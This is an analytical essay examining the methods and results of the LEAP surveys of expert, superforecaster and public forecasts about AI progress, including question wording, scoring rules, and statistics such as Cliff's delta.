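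The best share to report also depends on the scoring. LEAP scores this kind of estimate by its squared distance from the outcome, which makes the average, 36%, the best answer. If it used the plain distance, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier world. Bouchard overlooks this in the example of a volcano with a 51% chance of erupting. Volcanologists will later agree on whether it erupted, so Bouchard reasons that a forecaster should answer that 100% of them will say it did. Under LEAP's scoring, the best answer is 51%, the same as the probability. So a forecast share can reflect a probability, but only if respondents know the scoring rule and average over possible futures, and probably few did both. titotal reports that one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question.

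FRI defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a panel vote gives it something to score. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, added that the question separates a person's own bias from the forecast. A stubborn expert who will call any outcome "rapid" can still report honestly what colleagues will say. Karger also argued that the criticism had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that scoring matters, but replied that the same answer could come from someone who expects a 50% chance of rapid progress or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly, and then asking separately how the panel would vote.

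FRI corrected the wording in the report and the announcement, so the 23% now refers to a share of panelists. At least one reposted copy of the report still has the old wording in its summary.

The error matters for comparing the groups because this was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts. The public's average for "rapid" was 26%, against 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. The three-point gap between the public and the experts could easily come from different opinions about the panel. Suppose both groups expect 90% of panelists to recognise rapid progress if it happens. If the experts think 10% would choose "rapid" even in a slower world, their 23% corresponds to a 16% chance of rapid progress. If the public thinks 15% would, its 26% corresponds to a 15% chance, which is lower than the experts'.

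People with no opinion could produce the same result. The three percentages had to add up to 100, so someone without a view might well give each scenario a third. If 30% of the public did that and everyone else averaged 23%, the public's average would be 26%. So the result is not good evidence that laypeople expect faster progress than experts. Karger is right that most of the report still holds, and setting this question aside removes an exception to FRI's finding that experts usually expect more progress than the public. The correction does more to weaken FRI's contrast between the panel and the leaders of AI companies, because the 23% was a main piece of evidence for it.

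Bouchard originally complained that the "slow" scenario already assumes a lot of progress and might push people towards higher forecasts. There was no option for AI staying roughly as it was in 2025. A LEAP author, replying unofficially, said that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard and those panelists can both be right, because the scenario combines capabilities that advance at different speeds. Its software tasks look much less ambitious now that OpenAI estimates a 35% success rate on its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks, but that estimate doesn't cover the scenario's dishwasher-loading robot. Murphy and colleagues' summary described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, a description that a respondent who had read about the robots would not have recognised.

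The Wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence is clearer because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a majority verdict before 2100 rather than a share of panelists. The answer still depends partly on what people think of the panel.

### Small probabilities

Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, respondents first read an explanation of the scale. It said that 50% meant equally likely to happen or not, 0% meant certain not to happen, and anything in between meant more likely not to happen.

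Such instructions may reduce the number of careless answers of 50%, but they help less when someone considers an event possible but extremely unlikely. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand will often round it to 0%, which rules the event out, or to 1%, which is ten times the person's actual estimate. An error of one percentage point would matter much less on a question about whether it will rain tomorrow.

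Question format distorts averages most. If 80 people give an event a 1% chance and 20 say 50% because they don't know, the average is nearly 11%, while the median stays at 1%. But the format also distorts the median when it affects almost everybody.

The way FRI asked about human extinction by 2100 changed the public's answers in a survey connected with the XPT, its 2022 forecasting tournament. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the question used a "1 in X" format and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

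In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that experts in the tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. How the public's estimates compare with these depends entirely on the format of the question.

| | Public answering in percentages | Public answering "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
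| Compared with experts' 6% | Slightly lower | 900,000 times lower |
| Compared with superforecasters' 1% | Five times higher | 150,000 times lower |

Neither of the public's figures is very reliable. A scale from 0% to 100% makes 5% look like a small number, and a list of freak accidents encourages people to think of odds like one in several million. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A better test would also include percentages with the rare examples, and "1 in X" with everyday ones such as a coin toss.

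Experts and superforecasters might plausibly be less swayed by the format, because many of them already had views about these risks or had more practice with small numbers. But even a much smaller effect would be large. If the format changed superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000. Karger concedes in the interview that researchers do not know how to collect forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

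Bouchard took the experiment as proof that wording can badly distort LEAP's answers. The LEAP author replied that it shows a problem with measuring small probabilities, not with framing in general. That seems right for most of LEAP's questions. A median of 18% of work hours could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of 750,000. Definitions can still change ordinary forecasts a lot. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median dates for AI doing all "occupations" and all "tasks" were 69 years apart.

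### Paying for accuracy

Prizes for accuracy encourage honest answers only if honesty gives people their best chance of winning. LEAP uses "proper" scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe.

For probabilities, the scoring rule is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

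The penalty for a quantile forecast depends on whether it is too high or too low. At the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. People therefore minimize their expected penalty by giving a value they think has a three in four chance of being exceeded. The penalties are reversed at the 75th percentile and equal at the median.

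These rules give people almost no incentive to report very small probabilities accurately. Misreporting a probability worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between the report and the belief. A person who believes that an event has a 1 in 15 million chance but reports 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.0001, which is too little for any realistic prize to make the difference worth thinking about.

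Poorly designed prizes can also undermine a good scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large rewards for the top performers can encourage exaggeration. If only the best of a thousand forecasters wins, someone who gives the same sensible answer as everyone else is unlikely to win, while an extreme forecast has a chance of standing out.

Prizes for accuracy are a weaker incentive when a question resolves far in the future. FRI can pay for a forecast about the end of 2026 within months, but a prize for a 2040 forecast would be paid only after about 14 years, if FRI still exists and can find the winner. To someone who discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 prize in 2040 is worth about $26 today, before allowing for the small chance of winning it. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, because no one would be alive to collect the prize. The money therefore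 gives people little reason to answer such questions carefully, though they may still do so because they are interested or want to be helpful.

FRI has tried several ways around this. When it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, it told respondents that it would never resolve the question, asked for their true beliefs and offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations. The prizes reward effort, but a well-argued forecast can still be wrong. For outcomes that no official source measures, FRI will ask the panel to estimate the true value when the date arrives, an estimate it calls a nowcast. This makes up for the missing data, but the forecasts still can't be scored until then.

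A third approach scores people against one another's answers instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the median forecast of another capable group and are paid for getting close. If members of each group expect the other to think hard about the question, their best strategy is to think hard about it too. In choice matching, people choose an answer and predict how others will choose. Each person's reward depends partly on how accurately the people who chose the same answer predicted others' choices. FRI can therefore pay out as soon as the survey closes, even on a question about 2100.

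Murphy and colleagues list both methods as candidates, and FRI is running experiments to choose between such methods. None of the questions in the first three waves was resolved this way, although FRI had told respondents it would use a method of this type for the progress-scenario forecasts. The scenario vote itself is different because it will actually take place, in December 2030, and FRI can count the votes.

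Scoring people on how well they match one another's forecasts discourages them from reporting what only they know. An engineer who expects a breakthrough after seeing an unreleased model would score better by predicting what less informed colleagues will say. If FRI scored the public against the experts in a parallel survey, laypeople would score best by guessing what experts think, and the survey would no longer measure what the public expects. Scoring each group against its own members avoids that problem but doesn't penalize mistakes the whole group shares.

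## How the gap between groups is measured

On the eight-hour question in Wave 8, the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. These medians don't show how much the two groups' answers overlapped. The same medians could result if almost every layperson gave a later date than almost every expert, or if both groups' dates ran from 2027 to 2060 and late dates were somewhat more common among the public.

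Murphy and colleagues report the spread of answers as well as the medians for the question about driverless taxis. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median layperson expected 12%. This eight-point gap doesn't show how much the two groups' answers overlapped. A quarter of the experts had central estimates of 10% or less, below the public's median, and a quarter of the public had estimates of 29% or more, well above the experts' median.

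A difference between medians also depends on the units of the question. Eight percentage points of taxi trips can't be averaged with seven years of software progress. To say how far apart two groups are overall, FRI needs a measure that works the same way on every question.

### Cliff's delta

Cliff's delta compares people instead of medians. It pairs every expert with every layperson and counts who gave the higher forecast:

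Cliff's delta = (pairs in which the expert is higher − pairs in which the expert is lower) ÷ all pairs

The measure runs from −1, when every expert's forecast is below every layperson's, to 1, when every expert's forecast is above every layperson's. It is 0 when experts' forecasts are higher as often as they are lower.

Suppose four experts forecast 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% for driverless trips, and five laypeople forecast 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 30%. The median is 20% for the experts and 12% for the laypeople, as in LEAP. Pairing each expert with each layperson gives 20 pairs.

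| Expert's forecast | Laypeople below | Laypeople equal | Laypeople above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 15% | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 13 | 1 | 6 |

Delta is (13 − 6) ÷ 20, or 0.35. It would still be 0.35 if the highest expert forecast had been 90% instead of 40%, because delta doesn't depend on the size of each difference. If every expert said 13% and every layperson said 12%, delta would be 1 even though the groups practically agreed. Reporting both the medians and delta therefore shows how large a gap is and how consistent it is.

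Across the questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means faster AI progress, Murphy and colleagues write that a random expert is 16% more likely than a random layperson to predict faster progress "than would be expected by random chance". This figure is almost certainly an average delta, though they don't call it one, because they describe individual deltas in the same words. For example, they describe a delta of 0.37 as "37% more often".

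The wording makes the gap sound larger than it is. If no two people gave the same answer, a delta of 0.16 would mean that the expert expected more progress in 58% of pairs and the layperson in 42%. The 58% is 16% more than the 50% expected by chance. Ties, which are likely because people favor round numbers, lower both figures. If a tenth of pairs were tied, the split would be 53% to 37%.

The groups overlap heavily. If each group's answers followed a bell curve of the same width, a delta of 0.16 would put the means 0.29 standard deviations apart, and the curves would share 89% of their area. Knowing only that a forecaster expected fast progress would tell you very little about whether they were an expert. Murphy and colleagues' heading for this result, that experts predict "much faster AI progress" than the public, describes the medians on some questions better than it describes a typical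 pair of one expert and one member of the public.

### The Mann-Whitney test

Even if experts and laypeople had the same views, two samples of them would rarely give a delta of exactly 0. FRI uses the Mann-Whitney test to judge whether a gap is larger than random sampling would explain. The test takes the same pairs as delta and counts those in which the expert is higher, plus half of the ties. This gives 13.5 out of 20 in the example, while chance alone would give 10 on average.

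The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference. In that case, all 126 ways to choose which four of the nine people are the experts would be equally likely. Of these, 58 produce a count at least as far from 10 as 13.5 is, so the p-value is 58/126, or 46%. FRI calls a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%, so this one could easily be luck.

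The same delta of 0.35 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference in a survey as large as LEAP. If two groups of *m* and *n* people don't differ, delta has a standard deviation of roughly √((*m* + *n* + 1) ÷ 3*mn*). LEAP's second wave had 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public, which gives a standard deviation of 0.039. A delta is significant beyond about twice that, or 0.08 in either direction. Without ties, a delta of 0.08 means that one group's forecast is higher in 54% of the pairs of one expert and one member of the public, and lower in 46%.

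Murphy and colleagues' results from that wave fit the formula. A delta of −0.093 on one drug-discovery forecast was significant (p = 1.8%), while a delta of −0.043 on another was not (p = 28%). With 58 laypeople instead of 1,022, the threshold for significance would have been about 0.16, and neither result would have been significant. A large public sample lets FRI detect small gaps, so a significant gap probably exists but may still be too small to matter.

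### Counting 68 forecasts

FRI's headline comparison applies this test to each of 68 forecasts from 14 questions in the first three waves. Many questions produced multiple forecasts because they asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each of several dates.

Murphy and colleagues chose questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. They had to convert some of the answers. On the question about AI's cognitive limitations, for instance, a higher percentage means less progress, so they averaged the percentages for the different limitations and subtracted the average from 100%. For the question on AI's effect on society by 2040, they used the probability that AI will matter at least as much as electricity did.

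The public expected less progress than the experts in 48 of the 68 forecasts (71%) and more in 14 (21%), with no detectable difference in the other 6 (9%). If the groups had been identical, chance would have produced only three or four detectable differences.

Two of the questions are examples of where such counts come from. The table gives delta for each forecast, which is positive where experts expected more. The drug question asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI.

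| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trips, 2027 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Driverless trips, 2030 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Seven of the nine differences on the drug question are significant, all except −0.04 and 0.06. The question accounts for four of the 14 forecasts in which the public expected more progress, and two of the six with no detectable difference. Its nine forecasts are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to nine, because someone who expects many AI-discovered drugs in 2027 will usually expect many in 2030, and a person with a high 25th percentile must have a median at least as high.

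The count also gives some questions far more weight than others. The drug question counts nine times, while the progress-scenario question, which contributes only the figure for "rapid", counts once. If FRI had asked about drugs for three more dates in the 2040s, the public would probably have trailed the experts in more than 71% of forecasts, even if no one's views had changed. A count with one result per question would be easier to interpret. The ambiguity of the progress-scenario question matters less here, because dropping it would remove at most one of the 14 forecasts on which the public was ahead.

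The tests are also unweighted, while the medians FRI publishes alongside them are weighted, so a median gap and its delta describe slightly different samples. Since weighting barely moved most of the medians, it is unlikely to reverse a result of 48 to 14, but it could change some individual outcomes where its effect was larger.

FRI left out the question on employment because rapid progress in AI could either destroy office jobs or create a boom that adds them. That was sensible, but it means the count doesn't show whether the public expects greater job losses from AI than experts do. Some of the questions FRI kept are also debatable. For example, AI's share of US electricity use could rise because people use AI more, or because its chips turn out less efficient than engineers hoped.

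FRI split 832 laypeople into halves by their accuracy on 24 earlier questions, and the halves differed detectably in about half of the 68 forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress in 28% of forecasts and more in 22%. Detectable differences are therefore easy to find in samples of this size, even among laypeople. The differences between experts and the public stand out because they mostly point in the same direction.

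### Superforecasters and the effect of a small sample

Murphy and colleagues compared superforecasters with experts on the same 68 forecasts and found no detectable difference in 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%.

| Compared with experts | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected less progress | 71% | 26% |
| No detectable difference | 9% | 69% |
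| Expected more progress | 21% | 4% |
| Average delta (positive if experts expected more) | 0.16 | 0.098 |
| Smallest detectable delta, approximately | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Sample size explains much of why the superforecasters appear to agree with the experts while the public doesn't. Only 58 superforecasters answered the second wave, so a gap between them and the experts had to be about twice as large as one between the public and the experts to be statistically significant. A delta of 0.16, the average gap between experts and the public, would have been borderline. In the table of driverless trips and drugs, five of the 13 significant results would clearly not have been significant if the public sample had been that small, and a sixth would have been in doubt.

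The average deltas are a fairer comparison than the number of detectable differences because they don't tend to grow with the sample. By that measure, the public is about 1.6 times as far from the experts as the superforecasters are, and both groups tend to predict less progress than the experts do. Finding no detectable difference in 69% of forecasts is weak evidence that superforecasters and experts agree, since a modest gap on most questions would have produced a similar count.

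Counting several forecasts from one question also distorts this comparison. The 4% consists of three forecasts, all percentiles of the same answer about the share of drug sales in 2040. The 26% consists of 18 forecasts, six of which are about driverless taxis. The gap on driverless taxis is large, with a delta of 0.37 for the median forecast for 2030.

### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

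Delta compares one number per person, but most LEAP respondents also gave a range. To use the ranges, FRI fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three percentiles, then takes the weighted average of the curves, which it calls a pooled distribution. This distribution covers every outcome that members of the group consider possible and gives more probability to those that more members consider likely.

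A pooled distribution can be wide because each person is unsure, or because people are confident of different things. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, separates the two exactly:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and another expects 26%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances of their individual forecasts are 36 and 100, which average 68. Their means are each 8 points from the overall mean of 18%, so the variance between the experts is 64. The total variance is 132, and the experts' own uncertainty makes up 52% of it.

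In LEAP's results, forecasters' own uncertainty makes up 49% of the variance among experts and 37% among the public. This share can fall because forecasters are more confident or because they disagree more with each other, so the public's lower figure doesn't by itself show that laypeople are overconfident. In the example, the share would drop from 52% to 21% if both experts halved their standard deviations. It would drop to 32% if their standard deviations stayed the same but the second expert's mean moved from 26% to 34%.

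Murphy and colleagues give enough detail on driverless taxis in 2030 to look at the two reasons separately.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 20% | 12% |
| Median 25th and 75th percentiles | 8% and 35% | 5% and 20% |
| Middle half of central estimates | 10% to 40% | 5% to 29% |
| Middle half of pooled distribution | 7% to 46% | 4% to 31% |
| Own uncertainty as a share of variance | 53% | 34% |

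Measured in percentage points, the public gave much narrower ranges than experts (15 points against 27) and disagreed slightly less with one another (24 points against 30). The public's narrower ranges may reflect its lower forecasts rather than greater confidence, because people tend to give narrower ranges around smaller numbers. Relative to each group's median, the public's ranges were nearly as wide as the experts' (1.25 times the median against 1.35), and its disagreement was larger (2 times the median against 1.5). By this relative measure, the public's 34% mostly reflects disagreement among its members.

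Overconfidence can only be established by comparing people's ranges with outcomes. If someone's 25th and 75th percentiles are well judged, about half of all outcomes will fall between them. A person whose ranges contain 30 out of 100 outcomes is overconfident, and one whose ranges contain 70 is underconfident. Murphy and colleagues plan to make this comparison as questions resolve. Until then, there is some reason to suspect the public of overconfidence, because people who know less about a subject should be less sure of their answers, and the public's ranges on driverless taxis were no wider than the experts' by either measure. The experts' ranges could also be too narrow.

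The percentages also depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes. FRI doesn't ask for estimates below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, so the fitted curve determines how that outer half of each person's probability is spread, and variance is especially sensitive to values far from the mean. A pooled distribution also isn't necessarily the group's best forecast. Averaging the curves of well-calibrated people generally produces a curve that is not well calibrated, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

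Variance in forecasts can also be split by what forecasters disagree about. One economist may forecast higher growth than another because they think rapid AI progress is more likely, or because they think it would do more for the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates these two sources and finds that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it will arrive.

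## What each group expects of AI capabilities and adoption

Experts, superforecasters and the public all expect AI to become much more capable and more widely used by 2030. But on most of LEAP's questions, the public expects less progress than experts do, and on several it expects a rise only about half as large.

The table gives each group's median for 13 forecasts. The ten from the first three waves come from Murphy and colleagues and from LEAP's Wave 2 report. The two from Wave 4 come from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The one from Wave 5 comes from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which quotes FRI's results. "Similar" means FRI's write-up describes the forecast as similar to the experts' without giving a number.

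| Forecast | Surveyed | Starting value | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 75% | Similar | 50% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Summer 2025 | 0.27% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Aug–Sept 2025 | – | 60% | Similar | Similar |
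| AI's share of US electricity, 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | 1% | 7% | 6% | Similar |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales, 2040 | Aug–Sept 2025 | – | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Share of medical papers that use AI, 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | About 3% | 30% | Above the public | 24% |
| Work hours with help from generative AI, 2030 | Autumn 2025 | 2% | 18% | Similar | 10% |
| Global private investment in AI, 2030 | Autumn 2025 | $130bn | $260bn | Similar | $183bn |
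| US adults who use AI for companionship daily, 2040 | Autumn 2025 | 6% | 30% | Similar | 20% |
| Average score of the best closed models on four tests, 2030 | Autumn 2025 | 30% | 70% | Similar | 48% |
| Hyperscale data-centre capacity, 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 36 GW | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with at most five staff are each worth $10bn | Nov–Dec 2025 | – | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Published Feb 2026 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

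Closed models are those whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The four tests are FrontierMath, its harder fourth tier, a set of software repair tasks and a set of abstract puzzles. A hyperscale data centre has a capacity of at least 100 megawatts. ForecastBench is FRI's test of how accurately AI systems forecast, and the score to beat is one superforecasters set in 2024.

FRI also publishes respondents' written arguments for their answers, grouped by whether they support high or low forecasts. According to LEAP, this analysis draws on more than 600,000 words from experts and superforecasters. The arguments therefore explain why informed people disagree, but they may not be the ones that persuaded the public.

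### How much less the public expects

The public's median implies less progress than the experts' in ten of the 13 forecasts, about the same in two and more in one. Experts expected the share of work hours with AI help to rise by 16 percentage points from its starting value, and the public expected half that, 8 points. The change the public expected was 55% of the change experts expected for FrontierMath, 59% for driverless trips, 58% for companionship, 41% for private investment and 84% for data-centre capacity.

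Data centres may be an exception because the International Energy Agency had already projected 62 to 108 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity by 2030. All three groups' medians are within seven gigawatts of the middle of that range. The public and the experts also agreed on electricity, where the question page quoted an estimate from Epoch AI. Agreement on these two questions may therefore come more from these figures than from a shared view of the technology.

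The groups' median forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems also agree, but individual experts differed widely. A quarter of them gave AI a chance of 30% or less by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81%. According to Murphy and colleagues, forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One forecaster who gave a low probability cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

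Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. The institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, so a forecaster who thought only an award would count had to treat 2027 as almost impossible. A forecaster who counted any useful speeding-up of human work as "substantial" help would have given a much higher probability, even while expecting the same progress.

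On one question from Wave 2 that isn't in the table, the public seemed more hopeful than experts. FRI listed seven weaknesses of current AI systems and asked what share of LEAP's experts would call each one serious at the end of 2030. The experts' medians ranged from 20% for poor long-term memory to 55% for weak metacognition, which includes failing to notice one's own errors, with poor handling of the physical world at 50%. Their average was 39%. The public's medians were all between 25% and 35%.

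The public's nearly identical answers suggest that many laypeople had no view on which weaknesses would last, rather than that they were optimistic about robots. A roboticist among the forecasters wrote that AI for robots is severely short of data. Another respondent explained that developers have to put robots to work in the real world to collect that data, which is hard to do on a large scale. Someone who knows this has a reason to expect trouble with robots to outlast trouble with memory.

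### Where superforecasters expect less than the public

Superforecasters expected less than the public did on some questions. They were the most sceptical group about driverless taxis, forecasting 2% of trips in 2027 and 8% in 2030, while the public forecast 5% and 12%. They also expected the tiny $10 billion companies to appear two years later than the public did.

One respondent's calculation, which Murphy and colleagues print among the high forecasts, is a useful benchmark for the taxi question. Waymo had about 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026. If its fleet kept growing at that rate, 2.3 times a year, it would have 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030. At about 24 rides per car per day, Waymo would provide 1.4% of the country's 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030.

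However, FRI asked about the share over a whole year, which is well below the year-end figure when growth is fast. Steady growth at the same rate would give averages of about 1% for 2027 and 12% for 2030. The superforecasters' 2% for 2027 was the closest to this trend, while the experts' 7% was about seven times the trend figure. To reach 7%, Waymo would have had to grow much faster than its fleet plans implied, or another company would have had to contribute. The respondent who did the calculation thought that Tesla might deploy five times as many cars. The public's 12% for 2030 matches the trend, but probably by luck, since its 5% for 2027 doesn't.

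Forecasters who gave low estimates on this question pointed out that driverless cars had repeatedly seemed closer than they were. They also argued that Waymo had to adapt its system to each city, that it had avoided places with much snow and that its rides cost 30% to 40% more than Uber's or Lyft's. Superforecasters may have given more weight to the history of missed dates than experts did, but FRI doesn't break the arguments down by group, so this is a guess.

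The superforecasters' median for drug discovery in 2040 was three times the public's, but it is imprecise. Only 58 superforecasters answered the survey, and the middle half of them had central estimates from 15% to 70%. If their answers were spread evenly across that middle range, the margin of error on the median would be about 14 points either way, which would still leave superforecasters above both other groups.

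Part of the spread is probably because respondents read the term "AI-discovered" differently, despite FRI's definition. Many respondents with high forecasts expected AI to be a standard tool in drug research by 2040 and counted a wide range of uses as discovery, while those with low forecasts doubted that narrow tools would count.

Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI beating their own record on ForecastBench, 2028, while the public gave 2033. Good Judgment objects to calling them bullish, because many respondents who expected an early win also thought it wouldn't mean much. Many of the test's questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgment. AI systems also get many attempts, because FRI tests several every two weeks against a fixed score. If a slightly weaker system had a 5% chance of beating that score by luck on any one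 attempt, the chance of at least one win in 20 independent attempts would be 64%.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down the milestone. But FRI raises the same concerns about the data-heavy questions and the repeated attempts in its own report. As with the eight-hour question, some laypeople may have named a later year because they pictured a harder task than the one the test measures.

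### The public's flatter curve

The public also tends to expect slower growth between forecast dates. Each cell in this table gives the experts' median first and the public's second.

| Experts / public | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 31% / 27% | 55% / 38% | 75% / 50% | – |
| Best closed models on four tests | 35% / 31% | 50% / 40% | 70% / 48% | – |
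| Driverless trips | – | 7% / 5% | 20% / 12% | – |
| Private investment in AI | – | $200bn / $160bn | $260bn / $183bn | – |
| AI-discovered drugs | – | 1.6% / 2.5% | 5% / similar | 25% / 15% |

Between 2027 and 2030, experts expected the best FrontierMath score to rise by 20 points, while the public expected a rise of 12. Experts expected a further $60 billion of investment and the public $23 billion. Experts expected the share of trips that are driverless to grow 2.9-fold and the public 2.4-fold. The difference was largest for drug sales, which experts expected to grow about sixteenfold between 2027 and 2040 and the public sixfold. The public's forecast for drug sales was higher than the experts' for 2027, about the same for 2030 and lower for 2040.

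Superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for the share of trips that would be driverless, but they expected that share to quadruple between 2027 and 2030, faster growth than either of the other groups expected.

The dates for an AI that can do eight-hour software tasks also fit the pattern, since the public nearly matched the experts on progress in 2026 and then put the milestone seven years later. The public's flatter curve is common in LEAP's results but not universal. In the forecasts about tiny companies, the public's expectations rose fastest. All three groups gave a 5% chance that three such companies would exist by the end of 2027, but the public's probability reached 50% by the end of 2031, the experts' by the end of 2032 and the superforecasters' by the end of 2033.

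The drug forecasts cross because experts had a specific reason to expect low sales in 2027. Forecasters who gave low figures noted that a drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the US approval process, and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have entered the last stage of human trials. The question also counted only drugs that depended on AI methods from after 2022. Most drugs discovered that way in 2024 would therefore reach patients in the mid-2030s, so sales should be tiny in 2027 and could be large by 2040. People who don't know how long approval takes might well forecast steadier growth, so the public's higher figure for 2027 probably reflects unfamiliarity with drug approval rather than greater confidence in AI.

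This can't explain the other rows, where the public started lower and fell further behind. In the investment forecasts, laypeople seem to have stayed close to the $130 billion printed in the question. At the median, they put the 25th percentile for 2030 at $155 billion and the 75th at $220 billion, so a doubling over six years was outside the range they thought most likely. The forecasts count against another possible explanation, that laypeople extend trends in a straight line while experts expect growth to compound. One respondent calculated that a straight line would take investment to $242 billion in 2027 and $355 billion in 2030, and that constant percentage growth would take it to $360 billion and $997 billion. The public's forecast of $183 billion for 2030 was far below the straight line, and so was the experts' $260 billion.

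Both groups also expected progress on FrontierMath to slow. The best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month. The experts' forecast for the end of 2027 implies a rise of 1.1 points a month after April 2025, and the public's implies 0.6.

Respondents disagreed about the slowdown partly because they placed the same score at different points on an S-curve, the shape test scores often follow as they rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. One high forecaster expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%, while many low forecasters thought the fastest progress was over. A symmetrical S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so the fastest progress could be over at 19% only if models would never score above 38%. About a quarter of the public gave a central forecast for 2030 of 35% or less, which is consistent with such a ceiling.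 Most experts cannot have expected one that low, because three quarters of them forecast at least 60%. A model had already scored 29% by August 2025.

Low forecasters also made arguments that don't depend on a low ceiling. They thought developers would run short of high-quality mathematical writing to train on, or lose interest in the test. One mathematician doubted that systems trained on patterns in language could ever be creative enough for advanced mathematics.

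Experts' forecasts can also rise too slowly. In Wave 4, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary includes no public median for this question or for top AI companies' value per employee, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030.

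### Low forecasts that don't imply weak AI

Some respondents gave low forecasts because they expected AI to be so useful that the official measure would miss it. On the question about work hours, one asked what would happen if AI cut the time needed to write a legal brief from five hours to 30 minutes. Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week and writes one brief. If AI helps throughout the five hours, it assists with 12.5% of the week. If AI reduces the job to half an hour and the lawyer fills the rest of the time with unassisted work, the share drops to about 1.3%. If AI replaces the lawyer, the lawyer's hours disappear from the statistics.

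The question about scientific papers had a similar weakness. FRI will resolve the question by repeating a study that looked for signs of AI in abstracts. Many respondents predicted low numbers because they expected AI to become as ordinary as the computer, which scientists don't mention using in their abstracts. Others replied that major publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use, though authors may do so only in the body of the paper.

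Private investment could also understate AI's growth. It covers money that startups raise privately, and one low forecaster expected leading companies to mature, merge or find other sources of funds. Investors might also stop labelling companies as AI companies once every company used the technology. Many other low forecasters thought the market was a bubble.

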